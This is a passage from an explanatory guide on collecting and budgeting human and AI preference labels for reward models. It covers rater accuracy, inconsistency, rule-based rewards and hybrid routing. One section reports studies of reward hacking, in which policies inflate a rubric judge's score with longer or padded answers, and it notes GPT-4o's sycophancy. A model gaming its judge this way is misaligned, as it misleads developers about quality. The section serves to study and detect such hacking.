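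$$n(2a-1)^2$$

| Accuracy of one rater | Accuracy of three votes | Signal from 3,000 single labels | Signal from 1,000 majority labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 65% | 120 | 88 |
| 75% | 84% | 750 | 473 |
| 90% | 97% | 1,920 | 891 |

Single labels do better in every row, and by the widest margin when raters are most accurate, because extra votes then have few errors to correct. Close calls are expensive to label because raters are less accurate on them. By the formula, a fall in accuracy from 85% to 75% halves the signal per label.

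By this measure, the whole loss comes from reducing three votes to one. If the developer trains on all three votes separately, 1,000 comparisons give a signal of 750, the same as 3,000 single labels. The remaining disadvantage is less variety, since the reward model trains on a third as many prompts.

Developers can't observe raters' accuracy directly, but they can estimate it from how often raters agree. Two independent raters with accuracy $a$ agree with probability $a^2 + (1-a)^2$. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, researchers agreed with one another on 73% of comparisons, which corresponds to an accuracy of about 84% each. If each were 75% accurate, they would agree on only 62.5% of comparisons.

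Extra votes are still worth buying when a comparison costs a lot to prepare, perhaps because an expert has to write the prompt. At 75% accuracy, majority labels provide more signal for the money than single votes once preparation costs more than about 1.25 times as much as a vote. Extra votes also make sense on a rare topic where the developer has run out of prompts, or for safety cases where one wrong label could do real damage.

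Test sets are the most common case. Suppose a reward model picks the better response 80% of the time. If the test labels are right 75% of the time, its measured accuracy will be only

$$0.8 \times 0.75 + 0.2 \times 0.25 = 0.65$$

With majority labels it will be about 71%, which is closer to the truth. A developer who only wants to know which of two reward models is better is still better off with 3,000 single labels. But developers also use test sets to measure how good a model is and to examine its individual mistakes, and both require reliable labels. They can reuse a test set for many models, so the extra votes cost little per test.

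Buying a third vote only when the first two disagree always gives the same result as buying all three. At 75% accuracy, this takes an average of 2.4 votes per comparison.

Repeated votes can also help identify comparisons to leave out of training. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) describes a public dataset whose raters recorded which response they preferred and how strongly. The paper excludes comparisons with votes such as −1, −1 and 1 from training, because an average close to zero indicates a weak preference. This removes likely noise, but it can remove questions on which people sincerely disagree.

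### Raters who contradict themselves

Extra votes help only if raters have a preference to report. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that they often don't. Decades of survey research have found that people answer questions on which they have no opinion, or form one on the spot from whatever the wording brings to mind. Ghafouri and colleagues looked for signs of this in PRISM and in PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful prompts were. Both datasets use scores from 0 to 100 rather than comparisons.

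The paper compared each person's ratings of similar prompts and counted a difference of at least 15 points as inconsistent. By that measure, 20% of 683 pairs of ratings in PRISM and 36% of 673 in PluriHarms were inconsistent. The paper reports a much higher rate, 56%, for the typical PRISM rater, so the result depends heavily on how the average is taken.

In 44 of the PRISM cases, someone gave clearly different scores to the same prompt and response from the same model. One person rated a chatbot's reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 at different times. Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of the 44 cases as reflecting no real preference. They attributed another 14 to preferences formed on the spot. In one of these, a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model received scores of 87 and 54. A rater might see that answer as balanced one day and evasive the next.

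The wording of a prompt affected its ratings in PluriHarms. One person scored a request for steps to override a reactor's safety controls 100, and scored much the same request in more technical language 0. Across three pairs of prompts that the researchers judged equivalent, 17% of the ratings differed by more than 30 points. With so few pairs, the percentage may not hold for other subjects.

Filtering out the highly inconsistent PluriHarms raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. The more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores 13 points higher on average, so inconsistent raters differed systematically from the others, and their effect would not simply average out. Part of the link between consistency and higher scores could come from the scale, because someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 will look consistent whether or not they have read the prompts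 carefully.

Ghafouri and colleagues say it is still unknown whether filtering or down-weighting these raters would improve a reward model. They accept that many comparisons, especially between a clearly good answer and a clearly bad one, probably reflect stable preferences. Demographics, political views and psychological traits explained little of the inconsistency, so vendors can't remove it by recruiting a particular kind of person. Developers have to measure inconsistency by repeating some items.

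A developer who finds raters who often contradict themselves should compare the labels with and without those raters before removing anyone. If removing them changes few verdicts, it does little harm. If it shifts many verdicts in one direction, as it did here, the developer is also deciding whose view of harm to follow. Rewriting the question may help more than removing raters. When raters have no basis for choosing, as with two near-identical greetings, a "no preference" option lets them avoid guessing.

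### Raters who make the same mistakes

Reward models can tolerate a fair number of random labelling errors. When Shen, Sharma and Qin reversed 30% of the labels at random, reward models kept between 79% and 95% of their best accuracy. The lower figure may be close to chance, since guessing gives 50% accuracy and 79% of a best accuracy of 70%, for example, is about 55%. The models' predicted probabilities also moved closer to 50%, so the policy would have had smaller differences in score to learn from.

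Shared errors are harder to deal with, because if most raters miss the same flaw in a contract, collecting three votes will only repeat the mistake. Ye and colleagues tested how this kind of unreliable supervision affects training. In most of their experiments, a small language model replaced the human workers, writing example answers and choosing between responses for a larger model. The tasks were school mathematics, database queries and following instructions safely.

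The larger model first learned to imitate the unreliable example answers, and did better than the small model that had written them. Several rounds of DPO using the small model's choices then brought little or no improvement, and sometimes made the larger model worse. On mathematics, DPO did help when the choices always favoured the better answer, so the small model's unreliable choices were at least part of the problem.

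The researchers trace the failure to the constant $\beta$, which controls how closely the policy stays to its starting model. The policy overfitted the mistakes in the comparisons when $\beta$ was small, but when $\beta$ was large it couldn't move far enough to unlearn the errors learned from the example answers.

Their alternative, iterative label refinement, uses comparisons to repair the example answers instead:

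1. Train the model to imitate the example answers.
2. Have it write a new answer to each prompt.
3. Ask the rater to compare the new answer with the stored one.
4. If the rater prefers the new answer, replace the stored one.
5. Train a model on the updated answers, and repeat.

A wrong choice in this method leaves one bad answer in the dataset, which later rounds can still replace. The method did better than DPO in all four combinations of task and models. The improvements were modest, with scores in each combination spanning about 4 to 8 points. It also did better in a study where people wrote and compared answers under time pressure.

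The experiments used DPO, so they don't establish that RLHF with a separate reward model would fail in the same way. Refinement can't help when raters consistently prefer the worse answer. But on subjects where raters struggle, a developer could spend some of the money for new comparisons on checking the example answers that the policy learned from first.

### A budget for one year

The following budget is for a developer who has one chatbot and collects preference data every three months. It uses about $15 for a general rater's vote and $390 for a lawyer's, and lists the cost of instructions separately. It assumes no savings from active learning or AI labels.

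| Item | Quantity | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| New comparisons, one vote each | 16,000 | $240,000 |
| Two extra votes on the comparisons kept for testing | 2,800 | $42,000 |
| Audit of 400 old and 400 recent comparisons | 800 | $12,000 |
| Relabelling after a change to the labelling standard | 3,000 | $45,000 |
| Comparisons judged by lawyers | 200 | $78,000 |
| Instructions, trial rounds and staff time | | $60,000 |
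| Reserve for urgent work | | $23,000 |
| Total | | $500,000 |

The total matches Lambert's example of a small contract, but the developer spreads it over a year instead of six weeks. In each round, the developer sets aside 350 random comparisons for testing, enough to detect a fall of about 10 percentage points in the reward model's accuracy from one quarter to the next. Pooled over the year, the 1,400 test comparisons are enough to detect a fall of 5 points from the year before.

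The general raters' votes take about 3,800 hours at 10 minutes each, roughly a year's work for two full-time employees. A few part-time raters could do them all. Keeping the same raters from round to round would save on training and make the audit easier to interpret.

If the budget shrinks, the new comparisons are the easiest item to cut. Buying 8,000 instead of 16,000 saves $120,000, while dropping the audit saves only $12,000 and means the developer won't know which old labels still match the current standard. The audit should happen in the first month, because if the old labels do match, the $45,000 set aside for relabelling can pay for 3,000 more new comparisons.

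## Using AI labels and written rules in place of some human labels

An AI judge can label a comparison for about a cent. Developers can use one in three ways.

| Arrangement | What people still label | What the developer does when a rule changes |
|---|---|---|
| An AI judge labels every comparison | A sample for checking the judge | Rewrites the judge's instructions, reruns it on the stored comparisons and retrains the reward model |
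| A router sends some comparisons to people and the rest to an AI judge | The comparisons where human labels seem to help most | Does the same, and pays people to relabel their share |
| An AI judge grades responses against written rules while the policy trains | A small set of responses for testing the judge | Edits the rules and trains the policy again, with no dataset to relabel |

In the first arrangement, the judge receives the labelling standard, the prompt and both responses, then chooses one response. The order of the responses can affect its choice, so *PrivacyAlign* (2026), a project on training AI agents to protect private information, scores every pair in both orders and averages the results.

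The price depends on how much text the judge reads and writes. Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *HyPAC*, calculate it as

$$p_{\text{in}}\,n_{\text{in}} + p_{\text{out}}\,n_{\text{out}}$$

where the $n$s are the numbers of input and output tokens and the $p$s are the prices per token. Suppose a judge reads 1,500 tokens at $2 per million and writes 300 at $10 per million. The label costs 0.6 cents, or 1.2 cents with both orders, compared with about $15 for a general rater's vote. At that price, relabelling 12,000 comparisons after a rule change costs $144.

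Checking the AI judge against human votes costs far more than running it. Three human votes on each of 400 comparisons cost $18,000, which would buy 1.5 million AI labels.

### Rule-based rewards, step by step

OpenAI's rule-based rewards (Mu et al., 2024) are an early example of grading responses against written rules during training. Earlier methods, such as Anthropic's Constitutional AI, gave the judge model broad principles, such as choosing the less harmful response, without specifying what counted as harmful. Mu and colleagues broke their safety rules into narrow questions because language models answered those more accurately.

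1. The researchers write propositions, statements about a response that are either true or false, such as "contains a short apology" or "uses judgmental language".
2. They decide which combinations are ideal, less good or unacceptable for each kind of request. A request for help with a crime calls for a brief, polite refusal, while a safe request calls for an answer.
3. An AI grader reads each response and outputs "yes" or "no" for each proposition. The probability of "yes" becomes a number between 0 and 1.
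4. A simple model gives each of these numbers a weight.
5. During reinforcement learning, the weighted sum is added to the ordinary reward model's score.

The total reward is

$$R_{\text{total}} = R_{\text{reward model}} + \sum_i w_i\,\phi_i$$

where $\phi_i$ is the grader's probability for proposition $i$ and $w_i$ is its weight. Here is an invented example for a request for bomb-making instructions, with weights of +1.5 for refusing, −1 for judgmental language and −3 for disallowed content.

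| Response | Reward model | Refuses | Judgmental | Disallowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polite refusal | 0.4 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 1.82 |
| Judgmental refusal | 0.5 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| Instructions | 2.0 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.97 | −0.93 |

The reward model, trained only on helpfulness, prefers the instructions. Adding the rules puts the polite refusal first.

To fit the weights, the researchers had a language model write four responses to each of about 6,700 prompts: one ideal, two flawed and one unacceptable. For any pair in which response $a$ should rank above response $b$, the loss is

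$$\max(0,\; 1 + R_{\text{total}}(b) - R_{\text{total}}(a))$$

so it reaches zero only when the better response leads by at least 1. In the example, the polite refusal leads the judgmental one by 0.83, which leaves a loss of 0.17, and fitting would make the penalty for judgmental language a little larger. With only about 20 weights for each kind of request, this takes a couple of minutes on a laptop, and around 300 prompts per kind turned out to be enough.

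People labelled only 518 responses, which the researchers used to test and improve the grader's instructions. The grader's average accuracy on the propositions rose with its size, from 44% for the smallest model to 68% and 75% for the next two and 94% for the largest, which was about the size of GPT-4. These figures may be slightly too high because the researchers had tuned the instructions on the same set. Using a larger grader mainly reduced refusals of safe requests.

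### How the rules compared with human data

In the main result, a policy trained with rule-based rewards had an F1 score of 97.1, compared with 91.7 for a policy trained on human safety data. F1 combines the share of responses free of disallowed content with the share of safe requests that the policy answers.

| Training | No disallowed content | Safe requests answered | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness data only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
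| Human safety data | 100% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| Rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

The policy trained on human data was therefore safer, and the one trained with rule-based rewards did better overall because it refused less. On 790 unsafe prompts from real conversations, OpenAI's moderation model found no disallowed content in 99.0% of responses from the policy trained on human data, 95.9% with rule-based rewards and 73.7% with helpfulness data alone. A developer who considers one dangerous answer worse than several needless refusals might still choose the human data. For these tests, the researchers had already corrected an imbalance in the human data that had made an earlier policy refuse every safe request.

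Training with rules made better use of a small number of labels. When the researchers cut the human safety data to 518 responses, the resulting policy did slightly worse on both measures than the policy trained with rules. Different people had labelled the two sets, so this is only a rough comparison.

Using rules with a reward model trained on outdated safety data also reduced needless refusals by 10% and improved safety. Under this method, the change to the suicide hotline rule would require a new proposition, such as "directs the user to help available where they live", and some labelled responses to test it. The developer would still have to retrain the policy.

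### Written rules since 2024

OpenAI said in *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards* that it had used rule-based rewards since GPT-4's launch and planned to keep using them. It acknowledged that rules are hard to define for subjective tasks such as writing a good essay, and suggested combining them with human feedback. For example, a rule can forbid slang, while the policy learns from human comparisons what makes an essay coherent.

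OpenAI later extended the idea to checking content in live products. Its *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* describes Safety Reasoner, an internal model that reads written safety rules and judges content against them. OpenAI trained the model by rewarding judgments that matched those of human experts, and can update the rules faster than it could retrain a conventional classifier. But according to TechInformed, OpenAI cautioned that classifiers trained on large labelled datasets can still do better on some complex risks.

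The rules for the models themselves keep changing too. OpenAI's Model Spec describes how its models should behave. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) call it "a living document" and introduce a set of tests for how well models follow it. After editing a rule, a developer needs such a test to find out whether the model's behaviour has also changed.

By 2026, researchers were using written rules well beyond safety. In rubric-based training, each prompt comes with its own list of criteria, and the reward is the weighted share of those criteria that the response meets. For a medical question, the criteria might include naming the likely cause and saying when to see a doctor.

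### Choosing which comparisons go to people

Instead of replacing all human labels, a developer can keep them where they help most. HyPER, a router developed at the Allen Institute for AI, chooses a mixture of human and AI labels by predicting how good a reward model each mixture would produce. Miranda (2024), in *Hybrid preferences*, explains the steps:

1. Collect both a human and an AI label for each comparison in a dataset. HyPER's dataset, MultiPref, has about 10,000 comparisons labelled by people and by GPT-4.
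2. Build many mixtures from these labels, train a reward model on each and record its score on RewardBench.
3. Describe each mixture by how many comparisons of each kind went to people, for example those with long prompts or two similar responses.
4. Fit a quadratic regression that predicts the score from these counts.
5. For a new dataset, simulate many mixtures and choose the one with the highest predicted score.

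Because the method scores whole mixtures of human and AI labels, it can find that the tenth human label on a kind of prompt helps more than the thousandth. On MultiPref, using human labels for about 37% of comparisons worked better than using them for all comparisons. Miranda, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Preferences*, report that the chosen mixtures did 7% to 13% better on RewardBench than human or AI labels alone. Human labels helped most on prompts that were moderately complex or raised moderate safety concerns. Miranda suggests that simple prompts may not need human labels, while the hardest may be as difficult for people as for the AI.

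The router optimises for RewardBench, so its gains there probably overstate the benefit. When reward models chose the best of several responses on other tests, the advantage was only 2% to 3%. *Skywork-Reward-V2* also found that raising a RewardBench score from about 80 to over 90 did not reliably improve results on seven newer tests.

Training a router from scratch can use up the first year's savings. At $15 a vote, human labels for 10,000 comparisons cost $150,000. If the router sends 37% of 16,000 new comparisons to people, it saves about $151,000 compared with sending them all. Starting from HyPER's public data avoids most of the training cost, though a router trained on GPT-4's mistakes may not work well with a newer AI judge.

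### A guarantee on the error rate

Unlike HyPER, Zeng and colleagues' HyPAC method sets an upper limit on the share of wrong labels. It assigns each item according to how uncertain a model is about it. A fast model labels items below a first uncertainty threshold, a slower reasoning model labels those between the first and a second, and people label the rest.

To set the thresholds, the developer needs a calibration set with trusted labels. For each pair of thresholds, HyPAC estimates the error rate $\hat R$ and adds a safety margin:

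$$\hat R + 1.645\,\frac{\hat\sigma}{\sqrt{m}}$$

Here $m$ is the number of calibration items and $\hat\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the errors. HyPAC keeps the pairs of thresholds for which this total is within the chosen tolerance, then picks the cheapest pair. With 500 items and a tolerance of 5%, an estimated error rate of 3% passes because the total is 4.3%, but an estimate of 4% fails because the total is 5.4%.

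The true error rate should then stay within the tolerance with 95% probability. This rate is an average over future items like those in the calibration set, so the error rate in an individual batch can still exceed the tolerance.

The best-known result is a 78.5% cost reduction on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, with an average error of 4.0%. Savings on the other four tests were 46% for logic puzzles, 49% for general knowledge, 73% for harder mathematics and 86% for programming. An earlier router that relied on uncertainty but lacked this kind of guarantee exceeded the 5% tolerance.

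None of these tests involved preferences. The "human" labels were the answers supplied with the tests, and the researchers set the cost of each equal to that of generating 32,768 tokens, so the percentages don't directly measure money saved on raters.

Disagreement among raters also makes a 5% tolerance hard to meet. If raters match the majority view 80% of the time, even a judge that always agrees with the majority will have a measured error rate of 20% against single labels. HyPAC might then send almost everything to people. A developer would have to calibrate on majority votes and probably accept a higher tolerance.

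### Datasets that people and AI curate together

*Skywork-Reward-V2* describes one of the largest collaborations between raters and AI judges. The team gathered 40 million comparisons from public sources and kept 26 million. In each of eight early rounds, it:

1. had people check a small set of labels
2. trained a reward model on AI-labelled comparisons and tested it on the human-labelled ones
3. searched the unchecked data for comparisons similar to those the reward model got wrong
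4. had several AI judges label these, after showing them similar comparisons with human labels.

These rounds produced about a million comparisons. The team then processed the rest without human labellers. They kept the recorded choices that matched the reward model's predictions and used AI judges to assess the others.

In experiments on a single round, filtering with AI judges alone raised the reward model's average score by only 0.1 points, while human checking raised it by 2.3. Showing the AI judges similar human-labelled examples gained 0.9 points. The judges were models from 2025 or earlier, so AI filtering alone might do better today.

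How the raters worked mattered as much as having people involved. Raters who saw only the conversation and the two responses improved the score by 0.4 points, which could be chance, since the three sets of comparisons used in this experiment differed by up to 0.6. Raters who also had notes on the task and what a good answer needed improved it by 1.1 points. The gain rose to 3.2 points when raters also followed a detailed protocol, which required them to use a search engine for factual claims and let them use AI tools but left the final decision to them. AI labels may replace careless human labels with very little loss, but careful human checking seems much harder to replace.

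Many discarded comparisons became useful when the team reversed the recorded choice. Adding reversed comparisons to the 26 million raised the average score of an 8-billion-parameter reward model from 85.8 to 88.6.

Human labels can also guide an AI judge without retraining it. *PrivacyAlign* compares two ways of using notes in which people recorded which response they preferred, why, and what private information each response leaked. An AI judge can read the notes on a prompt when it scores a new response to that prompt, or the developer can train a reward model on all the notes. Only the reward model can score responses to prompts that nobody has annotated.

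### Whose standard do the rules express?

*Interpreting Black Box Reward Models* (Sodhi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes ARGO, a method developed at OpenAI that turns a reward model's preferences into a written rubric. A language model writes candidate rubrics, and an AI judge uses each one to compare pairs of responses. Reinforcement learning then rewards the rubrics that bring the judge's choices closest to the reward model's.

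The researchers applied ARGO to two reward models, one trained on preferences from people similar to ChatGPT's general users and the other on preferences from experts who knew OpenAI's rules well.

| Feature of the response | General users' rubric | Experts' rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Concrete content with small errors | Valued highly "even if minor inaccuracies" | Penalised if details are made up |
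| The user's assumptions | Accept them and answer confidently | Avoid overclaiming and excessive validation |
| Extra suggestions | Often welcome | Unwelcome if they overshadow the request |
| Missing information | Guess if the user invites it | Ask one specific question |

Suppose a tenant asks how to recover a deposit. One answer gives a complete letter with the wrong legal deadline, and the other gives a shorter letter and asks which country the tenant lives in. The first rubric would probably favour the complete letter, while the second would probably favour the shorter one. Sodhi and colleagues warn that training on the general users' preferences could encourage flattery like that of the 2025 GPT-4o update.

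The two groups also saw different prompts and responses, so differences between the rubrics may not come from values alone. A developer could isolate a difference in values by having both groups label the same 300 comparisons.

Written rules can also leave out part of what people prefer. In ARGO, the general users' rubrics were only about 76% accurate on new comparisons. The researchers don't know whether deleting an unwanted criterion from a rubric would remove the corresponding behaviour from a policy trained with that rubric. Simpler rubrics did better for the experts' preferences, where more direct criteria replaced the many overrides and score caps of early versions.

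### When the policy learns to satisfy the judge

AI labels tend to be wrong in the same direction. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models a judge's score as true quality plus bias plus random noise. If a judge adds half a point for length, averaging ten of its scores for the same answer reduces the noise but leaves the half point. A policy trained against that judge can raise its score by writing longer answers.

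Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured how far this goes. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions, using either a weak judge, GPT-4o mini, or a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B, to grade its answers against rubrics. Three leading models from different companies formed a separate panel. Every 25 training steps, the researchers counted the criteria that the training judge newly marked as satisfied but all three panel models rejected.

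| Training judge | Medical questions | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 39% rejected at first, 65% by the end | 63% at first, 75% by the end |
| Strong | 15% to 21%, with no upward trend | 19% to 28%, with no upward trend |

With the weak judge, the training score kept rising after the panel's score had levelled off. On HealthBench, a separate medical test, the policy's score peaked at step 200, and by step 450 it had lost a quarter of its improvement.

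The stronger judge made about a seventh as many mistakes as the weaker one, but both made the same kinds in almost the same proportions. They gave credit when a response met only part of a criterion, implied the required content without stating it, or was on the right topic but not specific enough. A second AI judge may therefore repeat the first one's errors.

A better judge can't fix an incomplete rubric. In the medical run with the strong judge, the panel of three models preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubrics, but preferred the original policy on 78.4% when it didn't. The trained policy's responses were more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much wordier. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded including something, and only 9% rewarded avoiding errors or unwanted content. Similarly, a policy could satisfy a rule about local suicide hotlines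 by listing numbers for fifty countries.

These results come from one training run per setting, and the panel could share some of the judges' blind spots. However, its members agreed with medical and science experts about as much as experts agree with one another.

Developers can watch for this problem during training. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) compares the training judge's scores at regular checkpoints with those of a stronger judge, which grades the same responses but is not used to compute the reward. If only the training judge's scores keep rising, the policy is probably exploiting that judge's mistakes.

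Mahmoud and colleagues also found a signal that developers could use to decide when to stop training, without an extra judge. They had the policy write answers with the rubric provided, then measured how much less likely it was to write those answers without the rubric. This gap narrows as the policy learns what the rubric requires. In all four main runs, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of the point where the panel's score peaked.

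### AI judges go out of date too

Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, trained judges on pairs of answers from older, weaker models and tested them on answers from newer, stronger ones. Every judge did worse on the newer answers to a set of difficult mathematics problems. To check whether the newer answers were just harder to judge, the researchers also trained judges on newer answers and compared both kinds on the same test. Training on newer answers improved results in every case, by up to 7.6 percentage points.

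Judges trained on newer answers did nearly as well on older answers as judges trained on the older ones, and sometimes better. Continuing to train an old judge on new answers gave most of the benefit for two of the three models. Judges also did worse on questions they had not seen in training, so a judge can become outdated when users' requests change as well as when the policy does.

All of the tests used mathematics or multiple-choice questions with one correct answer. There is less evidence about how fast judges become outdated when they assess subjective preferences, or when they are general-purpose models given instructions but no special training.

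Replacing an AI judge with a newer model can make labels inconsistent. If the new judge is more likely to choose shorter answers, labels from before and after the switch will reflect different standards even though the written instructions are the same. Developers should record the judge's version and instructions with every AI label, and run the old and new judges on the same stored comparisons before switching.

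### The human labels that remain

Developers need a random sample of recent human-labelled comparisons to check an AI judge. The 350 test comparisons per quarter in the example budget would work, since each already has three votes. If two raters agree on 72% of them and the judge agrees with a rater on 71%, the judge agrees with the raters about as often as they agree with each other.

The judge could still be biased, so the developer should look at the disagreements. Suppose there are 100 of them and the judge picked the longer response in 70. If length had nothing to do with the disagreements, that number would be about 50 and would rarely exceed 60 by chance. The developer can rewrite the judge's instructions and test them on new comparisons, because the original 100 shaped the new instructions.

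Written rules need labelled responses for each proposition, including enough for which the proposition is true. If only 5% of responses are judgmental, a grader that always outputs "no" is 95% accurate but misses every judgmental response. Mu and colleagues avoided this problem by generating responses that covered the full range of behaviour. With 50 true and 50 false examples, the developer can measure the rates of missed violations and false alarms separately, though each only to within about 8 percentage points when accuracy is around 90%.

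When the developer changes the labelling standard, people who understand the new version should label a fresh sample before the judge labels more data. Experts should label examples in subjects where general raters miss errors, or the developer will reward a judge for missing the same errors.

Before releasing a policy trained on AI labels or written rules, the developer also needs people to compare its responses with the previous version's, without seeing the rubric or knowing which policy wrote each response. With 300 such comparisons, the margin of error is about 6 percentage points, small enough to detect a preference for the old version as strong as the one in Mahmoud and colleagues' medical run.
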